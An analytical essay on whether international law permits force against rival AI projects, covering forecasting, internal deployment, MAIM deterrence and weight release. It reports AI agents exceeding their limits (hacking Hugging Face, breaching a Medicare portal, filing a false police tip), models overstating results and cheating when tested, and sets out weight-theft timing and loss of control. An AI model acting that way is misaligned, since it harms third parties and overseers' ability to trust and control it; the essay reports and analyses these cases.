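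### Can anyone forecast the crossing?

If developers could predict when an ability would appear, they could test at the right moment. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting test scores on past results from 38 models. Some used training compute and others just the release date. The best method used the release date to estimate a model's general ability, then used that estimate to predict its score on a particular test, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. They used a closely related method to forecast that the best agents would solve 87 per cent of SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. The actual figure at the end of 2025 was 81 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

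That is a good forecast, but it concerns the best model in the world on an ordinary software test. The forecasters Epoch AI reviewed came fairly close on the same test, with a median prediction of 88 per cent. They did worse on Cybench, a hacking test, where they underestimated progress. Many of those who gave reasons had assumed that developers would be reluctant to publish high scores for fear of scrutiny.

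Forecasting what a particular training run will produce is harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, explains that developers can predict a model's average error before training begins, but that individual abilities may appear abruptly. It also reports that the internal machinery for an ability sometimes forms before the ability shows in the model's behaviour, so a developer who examines the weights might get an earlier warning than one who only runs tests. A foreign government without access to the weights could neither examine them nor run the tests.

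Scores on mathematics tests can rise quickly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". The average gain was more than six percentage points a month. At that rate, a developer who tested every six months could see a score rise by about 40 points between tests.

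A high mathematics score is some evidence that a model is dangerous, because abilities tend to rise together. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single underlying factor explained about 80 per cent of the differences between models' scores on a range of tests. The model that nearly completed FrontierMath was also the first that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. A foreign analyst who saw only its mathematics score would have had good reason to ask about its other abilities, but the score wouldn't have shown whether the model could break into a power station or grow a virus, or what anyone intended to do with it.

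### What a foreign government sees

In the terms of the timing measure, the developer's own conclusion normally comes before S, the date when a reliable sign reaches outsiders. With Astra, the gap was about a day. That was close to the best case, and it depended on OpenAI's decision to publish. A White House official told Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay the release. If the developer's own government had to rely on a voluntary disclosure, a rival government could hardly expect to learn more. (Some laws now require developers to report to governments, though usually their own.)

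Unless the developer tells it about a dangerous capability, a foreign government has to spy on the developer or get permission to inspect. Public reports are summaries, and the developer chooses what goes in them. Anthropic may remove trade secrets, national security information and anything that could help an attacker, though it discloses that it has made each cut. It shares the complete version with at least 200 employees, which helps internal scrutiny but also gives foreign intelligence services more potential sources. Google DeepMind aims to tell "appropriate government authorities" about a critical capability if it poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not dealt with. A secret military project might publish nothing.

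The exception is that outsiders can learn about a hidden ability by becoming its victims. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier in the summer of 2026, its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Such harm would be better evidence than a leaked score, and if it were grave enough, the victim's state would no longer need to argue that a threat was imminent.

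### Applying the three tests

An evaluation showing that a model could help someone attack does not satisfy the strict temporal test, because it does not show that anyone is about to attack. But once the model has that ability, an attack could follow with almost no warning, so the temporal test has the same weakness here as it does for cyber weapons.

Training is the first stage at which the capability element of the last-window test could be met. OpenAI warns that a model able to exploit flaws in all kinds of software could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. It sets its thresholds with severe harm in mind, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

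Even so, crossing a developer's threshold is different from having the capability to mount an armed attack. Developers set these thresholds to decide when they need safeguards. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for instance, concerns help to novices, so reaching it is little evidence that a state has gained anything it lacked. In Hayward's clearest example of a lawful strike, the attacker had finished the code and was already inside the power grid. The owner of a general model may not have picked a target, written any code or gained access to anything. But a model like Astra would greatly shorten that work, and a government could fairly argue that an attacker who can produce a weapon on demand already has the capability.

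A dangerous capability that appears during training does not show that anyone has decided to attack. In August 2026 OpenAI announced what it had found, paused some of its work and invited outside testers, none of which suggests that it was preparing an attack. A military laboratory that hid the same result would look much more suspicious. But states keep most of their weapons research secret, including research they never use, so a state claiming self-defence would still need separate evidence of a plan to attack.

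The factor-based test is somewhat more favourable to the threatened state than before, because estimates of the harm's scale and probability no longer depend wholly on speculation about a future model. But the state also has more options short of force, especially against hacking. It can disconnect vital systems, ask the developer which flaws the model has found and repair its software, whereas bombing a data centre would leave the flaws in place. OpenAI was arranging to tell the software's maintainers about the two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found.

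### What would a leaked result have to prove?

An intelligence service might obtain test results showing that a rival's unreleased model has passed the threshold for cyber attack. Wright's standard requires a good-faith assessment based on sound evidence, and Deeks's example of a lawful early strike depends on concrete intelligence. No court decision or treaty establishes how either would apply to test results.

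The page might be a forgery, perhaps planted by a third country that wants the two rivals to fight. If it is genuine, the service has to find out which checkpoint the developer tested, with what tools, and whether the safeguards were on. The score could also be too high or too low. OpenAI did not trust Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench until it repeated the test with newer flaws. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also cheat when it detects that it is being tested, or misbehave because it has inferred that nothing real is at stake.

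A rough calculation with invented figures shows why one positive result is not enough. Suppose one leading model in twenty has the ability, and a test detects it nine times in ten but also gives a false alarm for one in ten of the models without it. Among 200 models, 10 have the ability and 9 of those test positive, as do 19 of the other 190. Only 9 of the 28 positive results, or about a third, are therefore correct. A second positive result from an independent test would raise the chance that the model has the ability to about 81 per cent. But two tests by the same developer are rarely independent, since a model whose training data included the answers may do well on both.

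For hacking, a state could ask for better proof than a score. If the leak included a working attack on a previously unknown flaw, the state's own experts could run it to confirm that the flaw was real. They would still have to show that the model had found it without much human help. There is no such quick check in biology, because confirming that a recipe works means making the weapon. For AI research, the evidence would be a record of how fast the developer was improving its models, which outsiders would struggle to interpret.

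The most convincing evidence would be the checkpoint itself. A state that stole it could run its own tests and settle most of the argument about capability. But the state could also use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks, so the theft that gave it proof would also make it harder to claim that force was the only reasonable option left.

A reasonable standard would therefore require the state to authenticate the result and confirm it through a source the developer does not control. The state should also connect the tested ability to a specific attack and show by other evidence that someone has decided to launch it. A government could object that this rewards secrecy, since the suspect holds nearly all the evidence the government would need. Schmitt made a similar argument about Iran, whose leaders had at least made threats. AI developers keep results secret for ordinary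 commercial reasons, so a refusal to publish proves very little. If another government had produced a credible leak and asked for an explanation, a refusal to let a neutral team test the model would count for more, but it would be evidence of something to hide rather than of a planned attack.

The standard also affects what developers are willing to disclose. OpenAI wrote "cannot rule out" as a precaution, before it had established that Astra was dangerous. If foreign governments treated such statements as grounds for an air strike, the developers that test most thoroughly and publish most openly would run the greatest risk of attack. They would have a strong reason to stop publishing, and outsiders would lose the one kind of warning that has so far reached them in time.

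## Does use inside the developer's own organisation open a window?

A developer can use a model internally long before releasing it. Staff may give the model access to the internet, the company's code and thousands of chips while the public doesn't know it exists. The model can then do harm directly, by breaking into someone else's computers, or indirectly, by speeding up the design of its successors.

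Outsiders have less evidence of internal use than of training. The methods that monitor a data centre's power use are designed to detect the rhythm of training, but a model writing research code is doing inference. The danger lies in the task the model is doing, which a foreign government can't see from outside the building.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built their deterrence proposal around the second danger, which they call an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from today's AI-assisted research because it is "fully autonomous". Once a model can do a good researcher's job, the developer can run many copies of it day and night, and each improved model can help to build the next. The first country to do this might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. It might also lose control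 of the resulting AI. Rivals would fear both outcomes, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to sabotage the project before either happens.

The sabotage would escalate in steps, which *Refining MAIM* (2025) summarises as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes and then wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, but represents its author's views rather than those of the whole institute. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to tell one another what would provoke them and to agree on ways of checking. They argue that the threat of sabotage exists already, because the largest data centres are hard to bury, most laboratories have lax security and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

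The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this proposal threatens action before one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which raises the legal dispute over striking an unfinished weapon. They write that states would disrupt projects they perceive as "imminent threats", but Wright's version of the law requires a reasonable and objective basis, which a rival's fear alone does not provide.

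Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war. They expect international norms to shift as governments come to understand superintelligence. Those norms may shift, but a state that bombed a data centre today would have to justify the attack under current law.

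A state does not need to invoke self-defence for every step it takes against a rival's AI project. Corn and Jensen thought that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would usually fall below the threshold of force. Imminence matters for missile strikes and for cyber operations that wreck equipment. This legal distinction does not settle whether any of these measures would stop a determined developer.

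In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that this kind of deterrence delays American AI development by at least six months. The figure is the product of three rough estimates: 70 per cent that China would expect superintelligence to disempower it, 60 per cent that it would then act, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down. These are personal judgements, but they show that the delay depends on several uncertain steps all happening.

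### Days, months or years?

The proposal works only if rivals have time to notice a recursion and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections say the step from automated research to superintelligence will take "months to years", which they think is plenty of time. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks describes a recursion as a fleet of thousands of AIs and expects outsiders to be able to notice it. Delaney adds that the early stages, when the developer is still scaling up the automated work, should be slow enough to detect. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could catch China off guard, but Delaney thinks this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

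Hendrycks and Khoja report the opposing view of the researcher David Abecassis that a recursion could take days to weeks. *Refining MAIM* gives no figure, though it mentions that some people find such a speed plausible. Its main objection would hold even if Hendrycks were right that a recursion would take months. It objects that a red line drawn at automated research is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Very little separates a fleet of AIs that writes ordinary software, which is acceptable, from one that designs a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal, which is not. Policing that line would require more precise monitoring and faster responses than governments can probably manage. Abecassis works at MIRI, so his view and the essay's objection are not independent.

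Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. They suggest that in that case governments could use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines, which MIRI also prefers.

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose superintelligence is five years away at the old pace of research. If automation makes research ten times faster, the five years shrink to six months. Research would have to be a hundred times faster to shrink them to 18 days.

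A hundredfold speed-up is hard to reach, because the work AI can't accelerate soon takes up most of the time. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and left the last tenth as slow as before, research would go only ten times faster. For a hundredfold speed-up, the slow part could make up no more than one per cent of the original work. Experiments take time to run on chips, however clever their designer is, and a leading training run lasts months. If each new generation of AI needed a full training run, recursive self-improvement could not finish in weeks. Abecassis's timescale is more plausible if large gains can come from better algorithms or from further training of existing models.

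Improvements may also compound, which favours the faster estimates. If the first new model took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into six months, but the first would take up half of that time. So even a recursion that lasts for months could look like ordinary research for most of that time, with the fastest progress coming at the end.

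### How good are AI systems at AI research?

Neither side had much direct evidence in 2025. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since tested one part of a researcher's skill, the ability to choose experiments and interpret their results. It gave models eight open-ended research problems. The model designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent, which was the same for every model, ran them until the model had used either 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours in all. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

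Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computation, at about a thirtieth of the average expert's cost. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best expert, but the size of its lead is uncertain. This measure of efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If the new trend lasted another year, the figure would reach about 37. However, the interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which gives a range of roughly 12 to 300.

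The change may also have been less abrupt than it appears, because when Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of the final results instead, they found an unbroken trend, with a doubling every 14.6 months. Both findings can be true if progress on a problem levels off after the first few experiments, since a slightly better model may then reach the expert's score much sooner without ending far above it. A government trying to estimate how fast a recursion would go could get very different answers from the same test, depending on which measure it used.

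*TasteVal* also gives the model the problem to solve. Epoch AI set a harder challenge in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, although they already knew of it. Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

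*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on evaluations of this kind, says that agents mainly lack creativity and judgement. It leaves open how quickly better training could provide these, and warns that compute or the need for real-world experiments might then become the obstacle. These results are evidence that a full recursion has not yet begun, but they are weaker evidence about next year, since developers replace their models every few months.

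### How much faster is research already?

Tests on selected problems can't show how much AI speeds up a real laboratory. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came closer to measuring this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

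They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Their main measure, a score combining many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

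OpenAI has reported a related trend. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes a rise in experiments per active researcher since January 2025, to a record in August. OpenAI's staff used its coding agent more over that period, but they also had more compute, so the rise can't be attributed to AI alone.

METR's finding had a large effect on forecasts. The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Until November, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the group's forecasters now think it will likely arrive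 in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

They reasoned from METR's numbers that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster. (On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) Their own most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They then made several new forecasts:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher would arrive |
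|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research skill | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

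The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them use Anthropic's data, and METR's estimate influenced the authors more than any other evidence. The earliest date also moves back when the authors require the model to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

These forecasts mostly concern when the recursion starts, but Hendrycks and Abecassis disagree about how long it lasts. There is less evidence about duration. A simple model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, puts superintelligence about a year away if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. In their original scenario, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence was spread over 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that real progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.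 At that rate, the same step would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

So even people who expect a fast transition, such as Hendrycks and Khoja, mostly expect it to take months. The evidence of 2026 doesn't rule out weeks, though. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The forecasts are also unstable. Between August and November, one group of specialists moved its expected date by a year or more because of a single report. A government using such forecasts to estimate N, the point of no return, would have had to move the date of its last chance to act by about as much.

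### How late do outsiders find out?

METR's work is close to the best view any outsider has had of internal deployment, and it depended entirely on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR disclosed that, to avoid helping other developers, the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A foreign government therefore could not check the published conclusion.

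The conclusion also came late. METR published its estimate on 5 November 2026, but the acceleration it measured had begun around October 2025. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because nobody can measure a change in the rate of progress until enough progress has happened. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Outsiders therefore learned of the possible crossing just over sixteen weeks after 15 July.

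Direct harm is easier to recognise than a faster pace of research, but outsiders can still learn of it late, as an incident in 2026 showed. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A rival government would have had less reason to expect to be told than Australia, which was the victim and is a close American ally.

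In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police had marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two months it took Anthropic to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 was a small model already available to the public, not a secret superweapon, but the incident suggests that developers don't always know what their own agents have done.

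An intelligence agency might find out sooner than the Australian government or the Philadelphia police did, since neither was looking for the incident. A company would also presumably notice a recursion involving thousands of its agents sooner than it would notice one false tip. But if news of a recursion took three months to get out, as news of the Medicare breach did, a government would have three months left of a six-month recursion, and a three-week recursion would already be over.

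### What developers have to report

Laws could shorten the delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply.

| Rules | Who receives the report | How soon after an incident |
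|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

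The California law deals with internal deployment most directly. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Quarterly summaries could give useful warning of a recursion that took years, but a recursion that took a few weeks could begin and end between two summaries.

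The deadlines for incidents are much shorter, but they don't start until the developer knows that something has happened, and they cover a narrow set of events. In California, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, and a steady acceleration of research would not qualify because it isn't an incident.

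The European rules have a different gap. They apply to models on the EU market. The AI Act's recitals exclude a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used its best model only for its own research might therefore have little to report about it until release.

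None of these rules gives a foreign rival the right to be told. California's emergency office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. The EU is a partial exception, since an American company might have to report a serious incident to authorities in Brussels and in member states. The AI Act also lets those authorities share confidential information with regulators elsewhere, but only under an agreement that protects its confidentiality. China would receive this information only if Washington or Brussels chose to pass it on. Trump and Xi's agreement to share information about AI dangers could provide a channel, but Washington would still have to choose to share the information.

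### Do the tests come any closer?

Internal deployment comes closer to meeting the strict temporal test only when someone uses the model to prepare a particular attack. A company that uses a model to write training software does not meet the test, because it is not about to attack anyone. If a military laboratory had given a model access to a neighbour's power grid and was about to order it to attack, the attack would be imminent on any reading, but this would be an ordinary case of a cyber weapon ready for use.

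The last-window test is closer to being met than at any earlier stage, but only in one of its three elements. If a recursion could end in superintelligence within months, a rival could plausibly argue that it would never have another chance to defend itself. The other two elements, capability and a decision to attack, are harder to establish. Deciding to automate research doesn't amount to deciding to attack. The superintelligence that the rival fears also doesn't exist yet, so counting it as a capability requires the looser reading that Schmitt tentatively applied to Iran and then seemed to withdraw.

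Hendrycks and Khoja offer two arguments that might supply evidence of a decision to attack. The first is that no great power could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence, whatever that rival promised. This is a good reason for fear, but it would apply equally to the most peaceful developer, so it can't show that anyone has decided to attack. The second is that a state which hardened its project against sabotage and refused to negotiate would confirm its "belligerent intentions". It might, but a state whose data centres have just been attacked has an obvious defensive reason to harden them, and the attacker can hardly cite the reaction it provoked as proof that it was right.

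The factor-based test is the most favourable to a threatened state. Automated research makes the feared harm more likely and leaves fewer opportunities to prevent it, and the harm could be enormous. The incidents of 2026 add little to the state's case, since small accidental intrusions don't amount to a continuing pattern of armed activity. Wright's requirement of clear evidence that somebody is planning an attack is still an obstacle. So is the requirement of necessity while the developer might agree to pause, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

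### A threshold nobody can date

A government that wanted to act on the day a recursion began would struggle to identify that day, because developers automate research one task at a time. AI now writes much of the code, chooses some of the experiments and drafts some of the results, and no single task marks the change from assistance to autonomy. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response, and Delaney calls the red line "fuzzy and continuous". An ordinary company trying to save its researchers' time would produce the same gradual change without any aggressive intent.

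Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation. Such vagueness may well make a rival cautious, but it is less useful to a state that has already bombed a data centre and has to explain why that moment, rather than a month earlier or later, was its last chance to act.

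Governments could instead set a numerical threshold, such as a doubling in the speed of research, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it would be hard to apply. In August, the public version of the company's risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version, and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

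## Is it too late once the model is released, stolen or copied?

Developers usually announce the date they release a model, whereas nobody can say on which day a developer's research became automated. But people use "release" for four different events, and each leaves someone different with the power to stop the model.

### Four kinds of release

The mildest form of release is access through a company's servers. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers, while the weights stay on machines the company owns or rents. The company can block a customer, filter requests or switch the model off for everybody, and its government can order it to do any of these.

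Switching a model off doesn't undo everything, because rivals may already have trained their own models on its answers, a technique called *distillation*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from three American agencies that six firms based in China had done this on a large scale to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The firms needed only access to the models, not their weights. A distilled model may lack some of the original's abilities, but the original's developer can't switch it off.

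Publishing the weights goes much further, because anyone can then download them. The website that hosts the file can delete it, the developer can forbid certain uses in the licence, and a government can ban the model on its own territory, but everyone who has a copy still decides whether to keep running it. The French developer Mistral offered its Large 3 model both through its own service and as downloadable weights. Mistral (2025) lists the model as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and directs customers to its successor, Large 4. But Large 3's weights have been public under a permissive licence since December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*, and people who downloaded them can keep using the model for as long as they like.

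After a theft, the thief decides what happens to the stolen copy, and the developer may not know that it exists. A criminal group might sell or publish the weights. A government that stole them would have good reason to keep them to itself. If it did, there would be two holders rather than thousands, and someone could still bargain with both. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, points out that deterrence by sabotage requires security strong enough to keep the weights from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects.

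An AI system could also copy itself to machines its developer doesn't control. The owners of those machines could still switch them off if they knew the copy was there. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face in July did so "on its own", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), but breaking into a company's systems is different from setting up a copy there.

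### How long does copying take?

Developers call each number in a model's weights a *parameter*. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the copying time. Some developers store each parameter in half a byte to save space, and others use two bytes to keep more precision.

| Connection speed | Half a byte per parameter | One byte | Two bytes |
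|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 11 hours | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |

Real downloads are usually slower than the advertised speed, but if everyone with a copy passed it to one new person every 2.2 hours, there would be more than a thousand copies within a day. A terabyte also fits on a portable drive, so the model can be passed on without an internet connection.

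A developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy the whole file, and staff might notice in that time. Without such a limit, the thief could finish in 13 minutes over a fast connection. OpenAI aims to raise an alert about worrying behaviour in training within 30 minutes, and no government could confirm a theft and decide on an air strike that quickly.

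Mistral's Large 4 is a real model of this size. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. The company opened a preview on its own servers on 6 October 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 October, with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities testing the model in the meantime. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by 29 October.

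Outsiders therefore had three weeks' notice of a release that nobody could reverse, and they could try the model beforehand. No earlier stage gives them such an exact date. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks. Mistral reports that the preview scored 28 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well a model uses a computer's command line, and that the published version scored 41 per cent. A government that tested the preview at the start of October would have underestimated the abilities of the published model.

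### What would "uncontainable" mean?

Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them. But N, the point of no return, depends on whether outsiders can still contain the *harm*, and the weights do no harm until someone runs the model.

Holding a one-terabyte model in memory takes at least 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, and in practice the owner would want 16 to leave room for the computation. Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters at a time, which reduces the computation but not the size of the file. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 16 H100s need only about 16 kilowatts, and a site just under the 10-megawatt threshold for satellite detection could run about 600 copies. Control over chips therefore limits how many copies people can run, but it will hardly stop a determined group from running one.

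The need for computing power limits some harms more than others. A developer that wanted to automate AI research with a published model would need many copies and a lot of chips for experiments, and governments could still cut off the supply of chips or electricity. Someone who wanted advice on making a biological weapon might need only one copy.

Hacking is in between, because defenders can repair the software that attackers exploit. Once everyone has installed the repair for a flaw, no copy of the model can use that flaw, although the model may find others. Defenders can use published models too. Large 4 scored 51 per cent on a test by Artificial Analysis that covers finding flaws, confirming them and repairing them without breaking the program. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another model with public weights, scored 57 per cent. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen,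 2026) reports that a Chinese open-weight model helped to contain the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. At the time, the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI, which might have kept such models from some attackers but could also have deprived defenders of a useful tool.

The safeguards inside a published model offer less protection. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about hacking. On its own servers, Mistral could notice a customer who kept making such requests and close the account. Nobody watches a private copy, and its owner can train it further until it stops refusing.

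### Is there a second chance?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a fairly hopeful view of a world in which dangerous models are already out. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on aligning every model or stopping its spread. They consider *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences. If they are right, people will still have many chances to intervene over a long period after a model's release.

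The argument is more convincing about ordinary uses of AI than about attacks. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, but a criminal with a stolen copy doesn't have to do either. Slow organisations may even help the attacker, since a hospital that takes a year to adopt a new tool may also take months to install a software fix. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' recommendation to invest in resilience, but it also means we can't rely on human slowness as a defence.

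Barnett and Scher are far more pessimistic. They consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think it would likely end in human extinction. On that view there would be no second chance. Kapoor and colleagues say that people who hold such views often assume a superintelligence would be "all powerful", and so ignore the obstacles that organisations and regulators put in the way of any technology. Barnett and Scher could answer that a system far better than people at every strategic task would find ways round those obstacles. Nobody has built such a system, so the models of 2026 can't settle the question. Large 3's weights have been public for a year without a catastrophe, but that isn't evidence about a model that could outwit its defenders.

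They also disagree about weaker models. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious groups. They doubt that better defences would be enough, arguing that biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

The point of no return depends on what people are afraid of. For hacking there may not be one, since defenders can keep repairing software and disconnecting vital systems after the model's weights are public. For a model that could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, publication might well be that point, because one copy would be enough and vaccines take time to develop and distribute. A superintelligence that had escaped control might pass the point before release, because it could do great damage from inside the developer's network even if its weights were kept off the internet.

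### Applying the three tests

The strict temporal test is easier to meet at this stage than at any earlier one, because the model is finished and anyone who has it and enough chips could begin an attack within minutes. But a release doesn't meet the test by itself, since thousands of people may download a model without any of them being about to attack anyone.

The copy's location also matters. *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), the Chatham House study that Tsagourias used in defending Israel's strikes, limits self-defence to attacks directed from outside the territory a state controls. Criminals could run a published model on rented chips in the country they wanted to harm. Stopping them would be a job for that country's police, and its right to use force against other states would be irrelevant.

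The last-window test fits the days before publication better than the days after. The days before Large 4's publication could favour a threatened state. The model exists and others can test it, so the state may have evidence of its capability. The developer has also announced when it will publish the weights, which removes most of the uncertainty about N if publication is the step that matters. By contrast, the analysts in the earlier example of massed troops had to work with a ten-day range.

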